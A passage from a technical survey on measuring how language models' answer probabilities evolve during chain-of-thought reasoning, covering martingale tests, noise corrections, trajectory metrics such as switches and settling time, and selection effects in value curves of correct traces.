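The two distributions also differ in runs without an artificial hint. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the answers a model gives before any reasoning with those it gives after reasoning normally. Their model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, specialises in predicting real-world events from news articles in the prompt. They ran it ten times per question with its normal reasoning and ten times without reasoning. To force an answer in the second case, they supplied an empty reasoning block followed by the opening of the answer field.

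The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets based on Al Jazeera's coverage. On the main test set, reasoning changed the answer to 33% of questions but improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. Most of the changes must have either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. A related measurement supports the first explanation. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and back to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues note that in these cases the correct answer was usually not among the forced candidates.

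In mathematics the gap can be far larger. When Zhou and colleagues forced the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer after 512 tokens, it was correct on 30% of 367 harder MATH-500 problems, compared with about 76% when it finished its traces. The models are too different for a clean comparison with forecasting, but the larger gap makes sense because a forecast often depends on evidence already in the prompt, whereas a mathematical answer may depend on intermediate results the model has yet to write down. A forced answer at the start is therefore a fair substitute for the finished one only on some tasks.

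### Tests based on the martingale property

In statistics, rational beliefs have the martingale property. A person with good reason to expect to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Several tests based on this idea check whether a series of beliefs moves predictably.

The meaning of a failed test depends on the quantity being tested. Exact continuation probabilities have to pass whether or not the model reasons well, so a failure points to a measurement problem, such as mismatched settings. Forced-answer probabilities may fail because the reasoning is useful. The language-model studies below test neither quantity. Two use beliefs that another model infers from the text, and one of those also infers beliefs from the model's actions. A third uses numerical representations of whole solutions.

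He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, regress the change in a belief, Δb, on its earlier value, b:

Δb = β₁ b + β₀ + error

The score is the estimated slope, β₁, which is zero on average for a martingale. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle. With a score of .10, a belief of .9 gains .08 more at the next step than a belief of .1 does. The score misses drift that is the same for all beliefs. If every belief rose by .05, the slope would be zero.

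To obtain the beliefs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each reasoning step and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim. They tested six models with three system prompts on forecasting questions, debates from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. Of the 54 combinations that used chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 had a positive score. The average was .037 for forecasting, .086 for paper decisions and .103 for the Reddit debates. Other models and two human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, with correlations between .72 and .88, although each person rated only about 20 problems.

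Even if the ratings are reliable, the score could reflect writing style rather than a change in opinion. Many essays begin tentatively and end with a firm conclusion. A judge would rate the ending as more confident in whichever direction the opening leaned, so the slope would be positive even if the writer's opinion had never changed. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, which is some evidence that the score captures more than style. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper decisions.

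*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies repeated attempts at a question rather than the path within one trace. It prompts OLMO-3.1-32B for a list of independent, complete solutions to one question, each with an answer, and turns every solution into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content). The embeddings drift over the first few solutions and then settle. The test uses neither measured answer probabilities nor a judge's ratings.

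Another test compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove that the two are equal on average for a rational reasoner. For a single answer with probability p, movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty is p(1 − p):

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₘ(1 − pₘ)

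In trace A, the probability of 18 goes .25, .20, .50, .40, .80, .95. Its movement is

.05² + .30² + .10² + .40² + .15² = .285

while its uncertainty falls from .1875 to .0475, a reduction of .14. Movement is about twice the reduction, but this is no evidence that anything is amiss, because the equality holds only on average over many traces.

From checkpoint 3, the probability can rise from .40 to .80, a movement of .40² = .16, or fall to .20, a movement of .20² = .04. Uncertainty drops from .24 to .16 either way, a reduction of .08. Movement doesn't equal this reduction on either route, but the average movement does, at ⅓ × .16 + ⅔ × .04 = .08. Trace A happened to take the route with more movement. If average movement over many traces exceeded the average reduction in uncertainty, the probabilities would be swinging back and forth more than a martingale can. If it fell short, they would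 be moving too steadily in one direction.

### Correcting the tests for measurement noise

Both tests assume that the beliefs are measured exactly, and measurement error makes even a perfect martingale look as if it overreacts. Suppose the true probability stays at .50 but one measurement comes out at .60 by chance. The next measurement will probably be lower, so a high reading predicts a fall, and the measurements move even though the true probability does not.

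Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, calculate the size of the bias. Let σ² be the variance of the error in each measurement, and suppose that errors at different steps are unrelated. For a true martingale, the measured slope then tends towards

−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

instead of zero, where Var(b) is the variance of the true beliefs. Movement increases by 2σ² per step, because every change involves two measurements.

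To correct the slope, they bring in the belief from one step earlier:

corrected score = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The error in bₜ₋₁ is unrelated to the errors in the two later beliefs, so it averages out. The correction for movement relies on the fact that an error in one measurement affects two successive changes in opposite directions. More frequent alternation between rises and falls therefore implies more noise, which the correction estimates and subtracts. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy beliefs, correcting for noise changed the slope from −.035 to .002, and the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction from .024 to −.001. The method would work less well with a judge that misreads an entire trace in the same way, because its errors would be related.

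Akke and colleagues applied the corrected tests to five models that chose chemical and biological experiments in batches, seeing the results of each batch before choosing the next. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning and estimated the probability each model assigned to a given ingredient or setting being part of the best candidate. The researchers also inferred a second set of beliefs from the experiments the models chose. The tests indicated overreaction at every step, the opposite of what He and colleagues had found.

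The two findings are compatible because new data arrived between steps in the experiments, while the entrenched beliefs developed through the models' own reasoning. Unrelated judging errors can't explain the entrenchment either. He et al. did not correct for these errors, but they lower the score, so the positive scores would be higher without them.

Anyone who runs these tests on measured answer probabilities needs the same correction. With 16 continuations per checkpoint and a true probability of .50, the error variance is .50 × .50/16 = .016. Over five steps in which nothing changes, noise alone adds about .16 to the movement, which is more than the uncertainty reduction in trace A. Here the evaluator can estimate the error variance directly from the answer counts. The error variance shrinks as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so the uncertainty reduction needs a correction too.

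## Measuring breadth, switching, movement and settling

To compare thousands of trajectories, an evaluator has to reduce each one to a few numbers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use seven metrics: the effective number of answers, switches, returns, path length, temporal concentration, directness and settling time. They compute these metrics from continuation distributions, but the formulas work equally well on forced-answer distributions. None of them depends on which answer is correct, so a trace that moves steadily toward a wrong answer can score the same as one that moves steadily toward the right one.

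For the running example, the results are:

| Metric | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effective number of answers | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Switches | 3 | 2 |
| Returns | 2 | 1 |
| Path length | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Temporal concentration | .86 | .93 |
| Directness | .58 | .43 |
| Settling time (threshold .8) | .8 | .8 |

### Breadth

The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy:

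S(p) = exp(H(p))

The effective number of answers equals n when n answers are equally likely. At checkpoint 0 of trace A, the entropy is 1.04 and the effective number is 2.83, so the outcome is about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.83 answers. By checkpoint 5, the effective number has fallen to 1.22. Its mean over the six checkpoints is 2.17. Trace B has the same mean because it has the same entropies.

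Mean breadth doesn't show when breadth changes. A trace with two evenly matched answers throughout has a mean of 2, and so does one that goes from three answers to two to one.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) instead computes an effective number using a measure based on 1/Σp², which gives less weight to unlikely answers than the exponential of entropy does. For an even split between two answers, both formulas give 2. For the distribution (.77, .115, .115), which has almost the same entropy as the even split, the exponential formula gives 2.01 and the other gives 1.61, so results from the two are not interchangeable.

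A model with a low effective number of answers may still be able to give others. Hou and Tang tested open-weight models on puzzles with several valid solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent one made up 58–72% of valid outputs, compared with about 26% if the models had sampled all six evenly. But when the researchers added facts that left only one solution, the models found it 95–100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely given it before. The extra facts also made the puzzles easier, so the experiment does not show that the models had considered those solutions the first time.

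### Switches and returns

Let Dₖ be the set of dominant answers at checkpoint k. It usually has one member, but has more if answers tie. The number of switches is the number of times the set changes:

switches = Σ 1[Dₖ₊₁ ≠ Dₖ]

The bracket equals 1 when the sets differ and 0 otherwise. A return occurs when an answer that stopped being dominant becomes dominant again. In trace A, the dominant answers are 12, 12, 18, 12, 18, 18. That makes three switches, and the last two are also returns, first to 12 and then to 18.

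Both counts ignore the size of the lead. A change from (.51, .49) to (.49, .51) counts as a switch although it moves only .02 of the probability, while a change from (.95, .05) to (.55, .45) moves .40 and doesn't count. Sampling noise therefore creates false switches when the top two answers have similar probabilities.

The treatment of ties also affects the number of switches and returns. If two answers are equally likely, 16 continuations will split 8–8 about 20% of the time. Under the definition above, a lead that passes from 12 to 18 through a tie counts as two switches. If 12 and 18 each had .45 at checkpoint 2 of trace A, the trace would still have three switches, but only one return. If the evaluator let the current leader keep its place in a tie, the same trace would have one switch and no returns.

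Switch counts from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how often the researchers checked the model's answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b choose moves in a text-based grid world and forced it to pick one of four directions at up to 80 points in each trace. The preferred move switched 6.0 times on average before it settled. Many switches can be short-lived. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found about three brief flips per trace in Qwen3 models on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

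### Path length, concentration and directness

Path length adds up the total variation distance between successive checkpoints. If Jₖ is the distance from checkpoint k to the next,

V = Σ Jₖ

The path length of trace A is .20 + .30 + .15 + .40 + .15 = 1.20. Trace B differs only in the fourth step, from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4. In A, the probability of 18 rises from .40 to .80 in this step. In B it rises from .55 to .80, so the step is .25 and the path length is 1.05.

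The start and end of a path are at most 1 apart, so any path longer than 1 must include some backtracking, where an answer gains probability and then loses it, or the reverse. Path length alone doesn't show whether the movement came in one large swing or many small ones.

Temporal concentration addresses that question:

PR = V² / (K Σ Jₖ²)

K is the number of steps between checkpoints. The name is misleading, because a high value means the movement is spread evenly. The measure ranges from 1/K, when all the movement happens in one step, to 1, when every step is the same size. Trace A scores 1.20²/(5 × .335) = .86, equivalent to moving by equal amounts in 4.3 of its five steps. The measure doesn't show when the movement happens, so a jump at the start scores the same as a jump at the end.

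Directness compares the distance from start to finish with the distance travelled:

R = TV(p₀, pₘ) / V

In trace A, the answer 18 gains .70 overall while 12 and 20 lose .45 and .25, so directness R = .70/1.20 = .58. A value of 1 means that no answer's probability reversed direction. Trace B is less direct, at .45/1.05 = .43, even though it has a shorter path and fewer switches. Its correct answer starts at .50, so it has less net distance to cover and the dip at checkpoint 2 counts for more. A trace that leaves its starting distribution and returns to it has a directness of 0, even if the detour was a useful check.

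If the answer distribution doesn't move, both ratios are 0/0. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues exclude these traces, which are the steadiest, from their directness averages but give no corresponding rule for concentration. Zero movement can mean that the model was certain from the start or that it stayed equally undecided throughout, and the effective number distinguishes the two.

### Settling time

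The settling time is the fraction of the trace after which one answer stays at or above a threshold, τ, until the end:

k\* = min{k : some answer a has pⱼ(a) ≥ τ for every j ≥ k}

settling time = k\*/K

With τ = .8, trace A settles at checkpoint 4, where the probability of 18 is exactly .80, so its settling time is 4/5 = .8. With a threshold of .85, the settling time is 1, which means only that the last measurement passed, and at .96 the trace never settles. When the probabilities come from 16 continuations, any threshold above .75 and up to .8125, including .8, requires 13 of them to agree.

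Settling requires support to stay at or above the threshold. In trace B, 18 reaches .70 at checkpoint 1, a fifth of the way through, but then drops to .40, so its settling time at a threshold of .7 is .8 rather than .2. Hou and Tang use a looser measure, the point where typical support for the eventual answer first reaches 90%. This happened between 40% and 80% of the way through the trace, depending on the model and the number of solutions.

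Settling time can also be defined without a threshold, as the point where the dominant answer last changes. Every trace then has a settling time, but an answer can settle while its lead is still small. In the grid-world experiment, the preferred move stopped changing at a median of .49 of the way through the trace, but its probability did not stay above .8 until .65.

With a threshold, some traces never settle. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues omit them from the average, which can make a model look more decisive than it is. If half of a model's traces settle at the midpoint and the other half never settle, its average is .5, the same as for a model whose traces all settle at the midpoint. Reporting the share of unsettled traces next to the average solves this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the point after which a forced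 answer stays correct, and keeps traces that never reach it, labeling them "uncommitted".

Unreadable outputs have their own category, so a trace can also settle on giving no answer if most of its continuations reach the 600-token limit before answering. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied how the first word of a trace affects its length. When they made a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 begin with "Okay" or "Alright" on GSM8K, its traces ran for about 1,000 tokens after the first 200.

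### Trace length and checkpoint spacing

Long traces have more chances to switch and move, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues divide switches, returns and path length by the number of steps. This makes the totals comparable but introduces another problem. Suppose the model in trace A rereads its work for ten more checkpoints after checkpoint 5, and the distribution stays the same. The middle column below shows the results for this longer trace, and the last column shows those for the original trace measured only at checkpoints 0, 2, 4 and 5.

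| Metric | Trace A | With ten more unchanged checkpoints | With checkpoints 1 and 3 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effective number | 2.17 | 1.58 | 2.12 |
| Switches per step | .60 | .20 | .33 |
| Returns per step | .40 | .13 | 0 |
| Path length per step | .24 | .08 | .23 |
| Temporal concentration | .86 | .29 | .93 |
| Directness | .58 | .58 | 1 |
| Settling time | .80 | .27 | .80 |

The extra checkpoints make the trace look narrower, steadier and much quicker to settle, although the model reached its answer in the same way. Only directness is unaffected. A model that routinely double-checks its work will therefore tend to look more decisive on these metrics than one that stops as soon as it has an answer. Reporting raw totals and the settling point in tokens alongside the per-step rates would show the difference.

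Skipping checkpoints makes the trace's two reversals disappear and reduces its total path length from 1.20 to .70. The trace then seems to move straight to the correct answer.

Biologists have the same problem when they estimate how far an animal has walked by adding up the straight-line distances between recorded positions. Noonan, Fleming and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data* that widely spaced positions miss bends in the path, while closely spaced ones add false movement from measurement error. If an animal walks 5 metres between readings and each reading is off by 10 metres, most of the estimated distance is error. Closer checkpoints along a reasoning trace likewise catch more real reversals but add more sampling noise. Two path lengths are comparable only if the checkpoint spacing and the number of continuations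 are the same.

### Variation within and between models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues asked how much of the variation in each metric comes from the model and how much from the task. They had 64 conditions, one for each pairing of their sixteen models with the four benchmarks, and divided the total variance of each metric into four parts:

total = model + task + interaction + within

The model and task parts reflect differences between the averages for each model and each benchmark. The interaction part reflects cases where a model behaves differently on one benchmark than those averages would suggest. The within part is the variance among traces from the same model on the same benchmark. The table gives the square root of each part, in the metric's own units, and the within part's share of the total variance.

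| Metric | Model | Task | Interaction | Within | Within, share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effective number | .529 | .323 | .466 | 1.09 | 66% |
| Switches per step | .160 | .079 | .129 | .270 | 60% |
| Returns per step | .021 | .017 | .034 | .123 | 89% |
| Path length per step | .164 | .068 | .103 | .204 | 50% |
| Temporal concentration | .211 | .070 | .092 | .254 | 53% |
| Directness | .159 | .087 | .104 | .299 | 67% |
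| Settling time | .160 | .065 | .167 | .322 | 64% |

The within part is the largest of the four for every metric. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't have one characteristic way of reasoning on a given task, and that the metrics capture meaningful differences between individual traces.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from these figures. The researchers took only one trace per question, so the within part includes differences between questions. For example, all of a model's traces on the same question might look alike, but settle immediately if the question is easy and late if it is hard. The within part also includes the error from estimating each distribution with 16 continuations.

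Several traces per question would separate these sources. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does this for benchmark scores:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The same formula works for path length or settling time. Measuring some traces twice would then isolate the sampling error.

Model averages can still be useful when traces vary widely. Correctness varies at least as much. If a model gets half its answers right, its individual marks have a standard deviation of .5, but their average over 1,000 questions is still precise. For settling time, a standard deviation of .322 over the same number of questions would give a standard error of about .01, far smaller than the typical difference between models.

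### Accurate conditions and short traces

To see which profiles go with which results, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues selected the quarter of the 64 conditions with the highest accuracy relative to other models on the same benchmark, and the quarter with the shortest traces. Except in the last two rows, the figures show how far each group was from the benchmark average, in standard deviations.

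| Metric | High accuracy | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effective number | −0.83 | +1.09 |
| Switches per step | −0.68 | +1.03 |
| Returns per step | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Path length per step | −0.85 | +1.23 |
| Temporal concentration | −0.92 | +1.27 |
| Directness | −0.14 | +1.30 |
| Settling time | −0.53 | +0.76 |
| Accuracy | 78.8% | 18.6% |
| Mean length in tokens | 240 | 56 |

The accurate conditions had fewer answers in contention, moved less and settled earlier. What movement they had came in fewer steps.

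Some of this follows from the high accuracy itself. If a condition is 78.8% accurate, the correct answer's average probability at checkpoint 0 is also .788, apart from sampling error. That leaves little probability for other answers and little room for movement. Augenblick and Rabin's equality implies that the squared changes in an answer's probability add up to at most p₀(1 − p₀) on average, where p₀ is its starting probability. This limit is .25 for an answer that starts at .50 and less than .05 for one that starts at .95. A narrow, steady path doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer also has one. But to show that a steady path contributes to accuracy, a study would have to compare traces whose correct answers start at similar probabilities.

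The short-trace group is even harder to interpret. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues associate its profile with efficiency and conclude that the best profile depends on the goal. But an accuracy of 18.6% is below chance on four-option questions. These conditions may have short traces and unstable answers because the models were too weak for the questions. If so, copying their profile would not make a better model more efficient.

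The group also had few checkpoints. A 56-token trace measured every 16 tokens has only four steps, compared with 15 for a 240-token trace. A path that moves in a single jump has a temporal concentration of .25 with four steps and .07 with 15. Directness also depends on the number of steps. If the probabilities follow a random walk, the distance travelled grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the distance from the start grows only with the square root of that number, so going from four steps to 15 would roughly halve directness. Dividing switches and path length by the number of steps doesn't correct either effect.

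Correcting for trace length can reverse a result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) computed the same kind of ratio for the path of a model's internal activations as it reasons. Harder problems initially appeared to have less direct paths, but they also had longer traces. After the researchers used regression to remove the part of directness that length could predict, the harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Answer probabilities are a different kind of data, but comparisons of their directness need the same correction.

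Within a single model, short traces can have the opposite profile. In the grid-world experiment, the preferred move settled at a median of 32% of the way through a trace in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest quarter. A short trace may mean that the decision was easy.

No profile is good in itself. Stable paths can end in wrong answers. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) scores traces by how stable their intermediate answers and confidence are. Correct answers mostly had high scores on all five mathematics benchmarks, but so did some wrong answers on the hardest ones. When a question has several good answers, as in Hou and Tang's puzzles, a narrow distribution means users see fewer of them.

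### Instruction tuning, model size and temperature

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also compared conditions that differed mainly in one respect. Instruction tuning brought the clearest changes. Across six pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned models had fewer answers in contention, switched and moved less, settled earlier and were more accurate. Larger models tended to differ from smaller ones in the same ways, but less strongly and less consistently across six comparisons. The researchers call all these comparisons descriptive, and two of the six size comparisons also differ in model version, because they set LLaMA 3.2 against the larger but older LLaMA 3.1.

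Other work supports the finding on tuning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that alignment tuning, which includes instruction tuning, cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the distribution of answers when models were asked to choose a whole number. In every pair of models, the instruction-tuned version had lower entropy than the base version, and some tuned models chose the same number almost every time. The most common choice differed from model to model, and the base version's choices did not predict it. Tuning can evidently narrow a distribution even when there is no correct answer to learn.

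Part of the narrowing on benchmarks might come from better formatting. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an effective number of answers of 1.38. If half its outputs were unreadable and counted as a third answer, the number would be 2.35. A base model that learned only to state its answers clearly would therefore seem to have become more decisive. Reporting the share of unreadable outputs at each checkpoint would make this effect visible.

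The temperature comparison used four models on GSM8K, at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. At 1.0, more answers competed, and the distributions moved more and settled later. Switching changed less. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others.

This result comes partly from the method. The continuations are sampled at the same temperature as the trace, as the martingale property requires, so raising the temperature changes the measurement as well as the reasoning. Even from an identical prefix, continuations at 1.0 will usually disagree more than continuations at 0.2. To isolate the effect on the reasoning, an evaluator could use one continuation temperature for all traces, but would lose the martingale property for at least one group.

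Greater variety can be useful when a user samples many responses. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that drawing more samples at one temperature eventually stops helping, but that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures.

These profiles may all look different in current reasoning models. Most of the sixteen models date from 2024, and only one, the distilled DeepSeek model, was trained to write long reasoning traces. The 600-token limit would also cut off many traces from newer models. In the grid-world experiment, the median trace for choosing a single move was 1,480 tokens long.

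## Following the probability of the correct answer

The metrics in the previous section treat all answers alike. An evaluator who knows the correct answer, a\*, can also plot its probability at each checkpoint. If the probabilities come from continuations, the plot shows the chance of finishing correctly:

vₜ = pₜ(a\*)

For trace A the curve runs .25, .20, .50, .40, .80, .95, and for trace B it runs .50, .70, .40, .55, .80, .95. The curve shows which stretches of text raised or lowered the model's chance of answering correctly. It is easy to misread, especially when a plot includes only traces that ended in the correct answer.

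### The value function

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called a value function, which gives the expected total reward from a given state onwards under a fixed policy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to written reasoning. The state is the prefix, each new token is an action, and the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is therefore the probability of a correct answer, vₜ.

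The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

advantage = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ

The five steps of trace A have advantages of −.05, +.30, −.10, +.40 and +.15. The training method VinePPO makes steps with a positive advantage more likely. Older methods of this type train a second network to predict the values, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that these networks were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. VinePPO instead estimates the values by sampling continuations from each step, and the models trained with it became more accurate on MATH and GSM8K. Most steps in the MATH solutions the team measured had little or no advantage.

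A step with no advantage can still be necessary. In the earlier multiplication example, the curve stays at 1 throughout, but the model needs the written steps.

Value also doesn't measure whether the steps so far are correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the correctness of past steps and the chance of eventual success could be unrelated. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B had to find the best dimensions for a box. The model applied a valid inequality that gave too loose a bound for this problem. Nothing it wrote was false, but its chance of finishing correctly dropped sharply.

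The value is also specific to one model and one sampling method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that feeding a prefix back to a model as text may not exactly restore the state of the original run.

### Eight kinds of success and failure

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort traces by whether the final answer was right and when the correct answer was dominant. They count an answer tied for first place as dominant.

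| Category | Final answer | Correct answer dominant at checkpoint 0? | At the last checkpoint? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Right | Yes | Yes | Dominant throughout |
| Rescue | Right | No | Yes | |
| Detour success | Right | Yes | Yes | Loses dominance in between |
| Fragile success | Right | Either | No | |
| Never discovered | Wrong | No | No | Never dominant |
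| Escape | Wrong | Yes | No | |
| Failed rescue | Wrong | No | No | Dominant at some point in between |
| Stochastic miss | Wrong | Either | Yes | |

Trace A is a rescue, because 12 is dominant at the start and 18 at the end. Trace B is a detour success, because 18 leads at both ends but falls behind at checkpoint 2. Trace A also has a setback at checkpoint 3, but it still counts as a rescue because that category depends only on the start and end.

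Fragile successes and stochastic misses occur when the outcome is still uncertain at the last checkpoint. From checkpoint 5 of trace A, one in 20 continuations gives the answer 12. If the model had happened to give that answer, trace A would be a stochastic miss with the same six rows of probabilities.

A trace's category depends heavily on the question, even though the category names suggest events within the trace. Checkpoint 0 is the bare question, so its answer distribution is the same for every trace the model writes in reply. If the correct answer leads there, the model cannot produce a rescue on that question, and if it trails, the model cannot produce a stable or detour success. The question limits the types of failure too. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs, the correct answer leads at checkpoint 0, so the other 40% must all be escapes or stochastic misses, however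 well or badly the model reasons. Two models may therefore have different mixes of categories because different questions are easy for them.

The "stable success" label is also sensitive to sampling noise, because a trace loses it after a single bad reading. Suppose the correct answer has a true probability of .55 at ten checkpoints in a row and one wrong answer has the other .45. With 16 continuations per checkpoint, the correct answer would appear dominant at all ten only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of traces would look like detours or worse.

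### Insights and tangents

The eight categories depend only on which answer is ahead. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* instead looks at how far and how fast the curve moves. The Apple researchers sampled 128 responses from each of six models to each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They kept the correct responses, left out questions that a model always got right, and divided each response into 20 chunks. After each chunk, they estimated vₜ from 128 continuations. They then recorded four features:

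- An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points in one step. The last two steps do not count.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, over one step or several.
- A late spike is a curve that is still below 5% at the second-to-last point, although the answer turns out to be correct.
- A curve is monotonic if no single step lowers it by more than 10 points.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Insights | Tangents | Late spikes | Monotonic |
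|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Under these rules, trace A would count as monotonic because its drops are only 5 and 10 points. Trace B would have a tangent because it drops from .70 to .40.

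The term "insight" fits some of the large rises. In one problem, writing 2024 in binary gives the required exponents, and the curve climbs when Qwen2.5-7B reaches this step. It climbs again in the same trace at the word "corresponding". The researchers found that without this word, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and get the exponents wrong. They call such puzzling rises "jumps". The 40-point rule also counts jumps as insights, so the insight column measures how often progress was sudden, whether or not the model understood something.

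The researchers conclude that reasoning models have more erratic curves and go on more tangents. This holds among the Qwen models, but the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, go on tangents about as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The difference between model families looks at least as large as the effect of reasoning training. Strong models also have fewer opportunities for insights, because a curve that starts at .80 cannot rise by 40 points unless it falls first.

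The monotonic column probably understates how steady the curves are. With 128 continuations per point, a curve that stayed exactly at .50 would show at least one false drop of more than 10 points about 70% of the time. Real curves spend only part of their length near .50, and the noise is smaller near 0 and 1, so they show false drops less often. The 30- and 40-point thresholds are far enough above the noise to avoid this problem.

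Results on other benchmarks vary with the task. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's curves were monotonic. On MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME, late spikes were rare for all six models (0.9% to 1.8%).

### Why the average rises among correct traces

According to the Apple study's proposition, the average curve among correct traces never falls. The researchers interpret this as "evidence accumulation" and say it led them to expect smooth, steadily rising curves for individual traces. They were surprised to find so many jagged ones.

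The proposition is true, but the rise comes from selecting the correct traces and is no evidence that the reasoning in them is good. This reading is an inference from the martingale property and does not appear in the Apple study. For a single question with starting value v₀, the argument goes as follows:

1. Of all traces whose value at checkpoint t is q, a fraction q finish correctly. That is the definition of the value.
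2. Traces with high values are therefore overrepresented among the correct ones. If a share f of all traces have the value q, then a share f × q of all traces have that value and finish correctly. Since a share v₀ of all traces finish correctly, the traces with value q make up f × q/v₀ of the correct ones.
3. Multiplying each value by its new share and adding up gives the average among correct traces:

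E[vₜ | correct] = E[vₜ²] / v₀

4. The average square on the right covers all traces, correct or not, and it cannot fall:

E[vₜ₊₁²] = E[vₜ²] + E[(vₜ₊₁ − vₜ)²]

Expanding the square also produces the term 2vₜ(vₜ₊₁ − vₜ), but this term averages to zero because the expected change from any prefix is zero.

The average among correct traces therefore rises at each step by the mean squared change divided by v₀. Squaring removes the sign, so a 30-point fall contributes as much to this rise as a 30-point gain.

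In the earlier example, at checkpoint 3 of trace A, the probability of the correct answer moves from .40 to either .80 or .20. The average squared probability after the move is ⅓ × .64 + ⅔ × .04 = .24. Dividing by .40 gives .60, as before.

The argument applies to any forecast that makes full use of the available information. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove a general version for statistical beliefs. If an event has prior probability p, a forecast of q is q/p times as common among cases where the event happens as among all cases. They remark that even the consequence for averages seems little known, although it had appeared in earlier work.

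The average probability of the correct answer can rise over correct traces even when the model does no useful reasoning. Suppose a model has no idea how to answer a question with four options, picks a letter at random in its first sentence and spends the rest of the trace defending it. The probability of the correct answer starts at .25 and goes to 1 or 0 after that sentence. The average therefore rises from .25 to 1 over the correct traces and falls to 0 over the wrong ones. A plot of these averages would look as though good reasoning had produced the correct answers.

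The proposition also allows individual curves to be jagged. The probability of the correct answer can swing widely along a correct trace, as long as the gains outweigh the losses on average.

A plot that compares correct and incorrect traces does contain some information. The gap between the two averages is

E[vₜ | correct] − E[vₜ | wrong] = Var(vₜ) / (v₀(1 − v₀))

The denominator measures the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and the ratio is the share of that uncertainty the text has resolved by checkpoint t. In the example the gap is .60 − .27 = .33, so one more stretch of text resolves a third of the uncertainty. If the gap appears early, the outcome was largely decided early, whether by a good idea or a random choice.

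*MARGE* (2025) reports a rising average of this kind for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and uses it to design a training method. To get more correct answers to hard questions, the method samples new responses from prefixes of a correct solution. Selecting for correct solutions does no harm here because their prefixes do have a higher chance of success on average, but this doesn't show that the steps in them are sound.

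Pooling several questions also weights the average curve for correct traces toward easy questions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. Its accuracy is 50%, but nine-tenths of its correct traces come from the easy question, so the average curve for correct traces starts at .82.

The average probability of the correct answer need not fall steadily among traces that end in one particular wrong answer. Hart and Rinott (2022) give statistical examples of this in a later paper with the same main title. Suppose 12, 18 and 20 each start at 1/3, the correct answer is 18, and the first half of the trace settles only whether the final answer will be 20. In every trace that will end in 12, the probability of 18 first rises to 1/2 and then falls to 0. Someone who studied only those traces might think that the model had been approaching the correct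 answer and then made a mistake.

### Late spikes and lucky guesses
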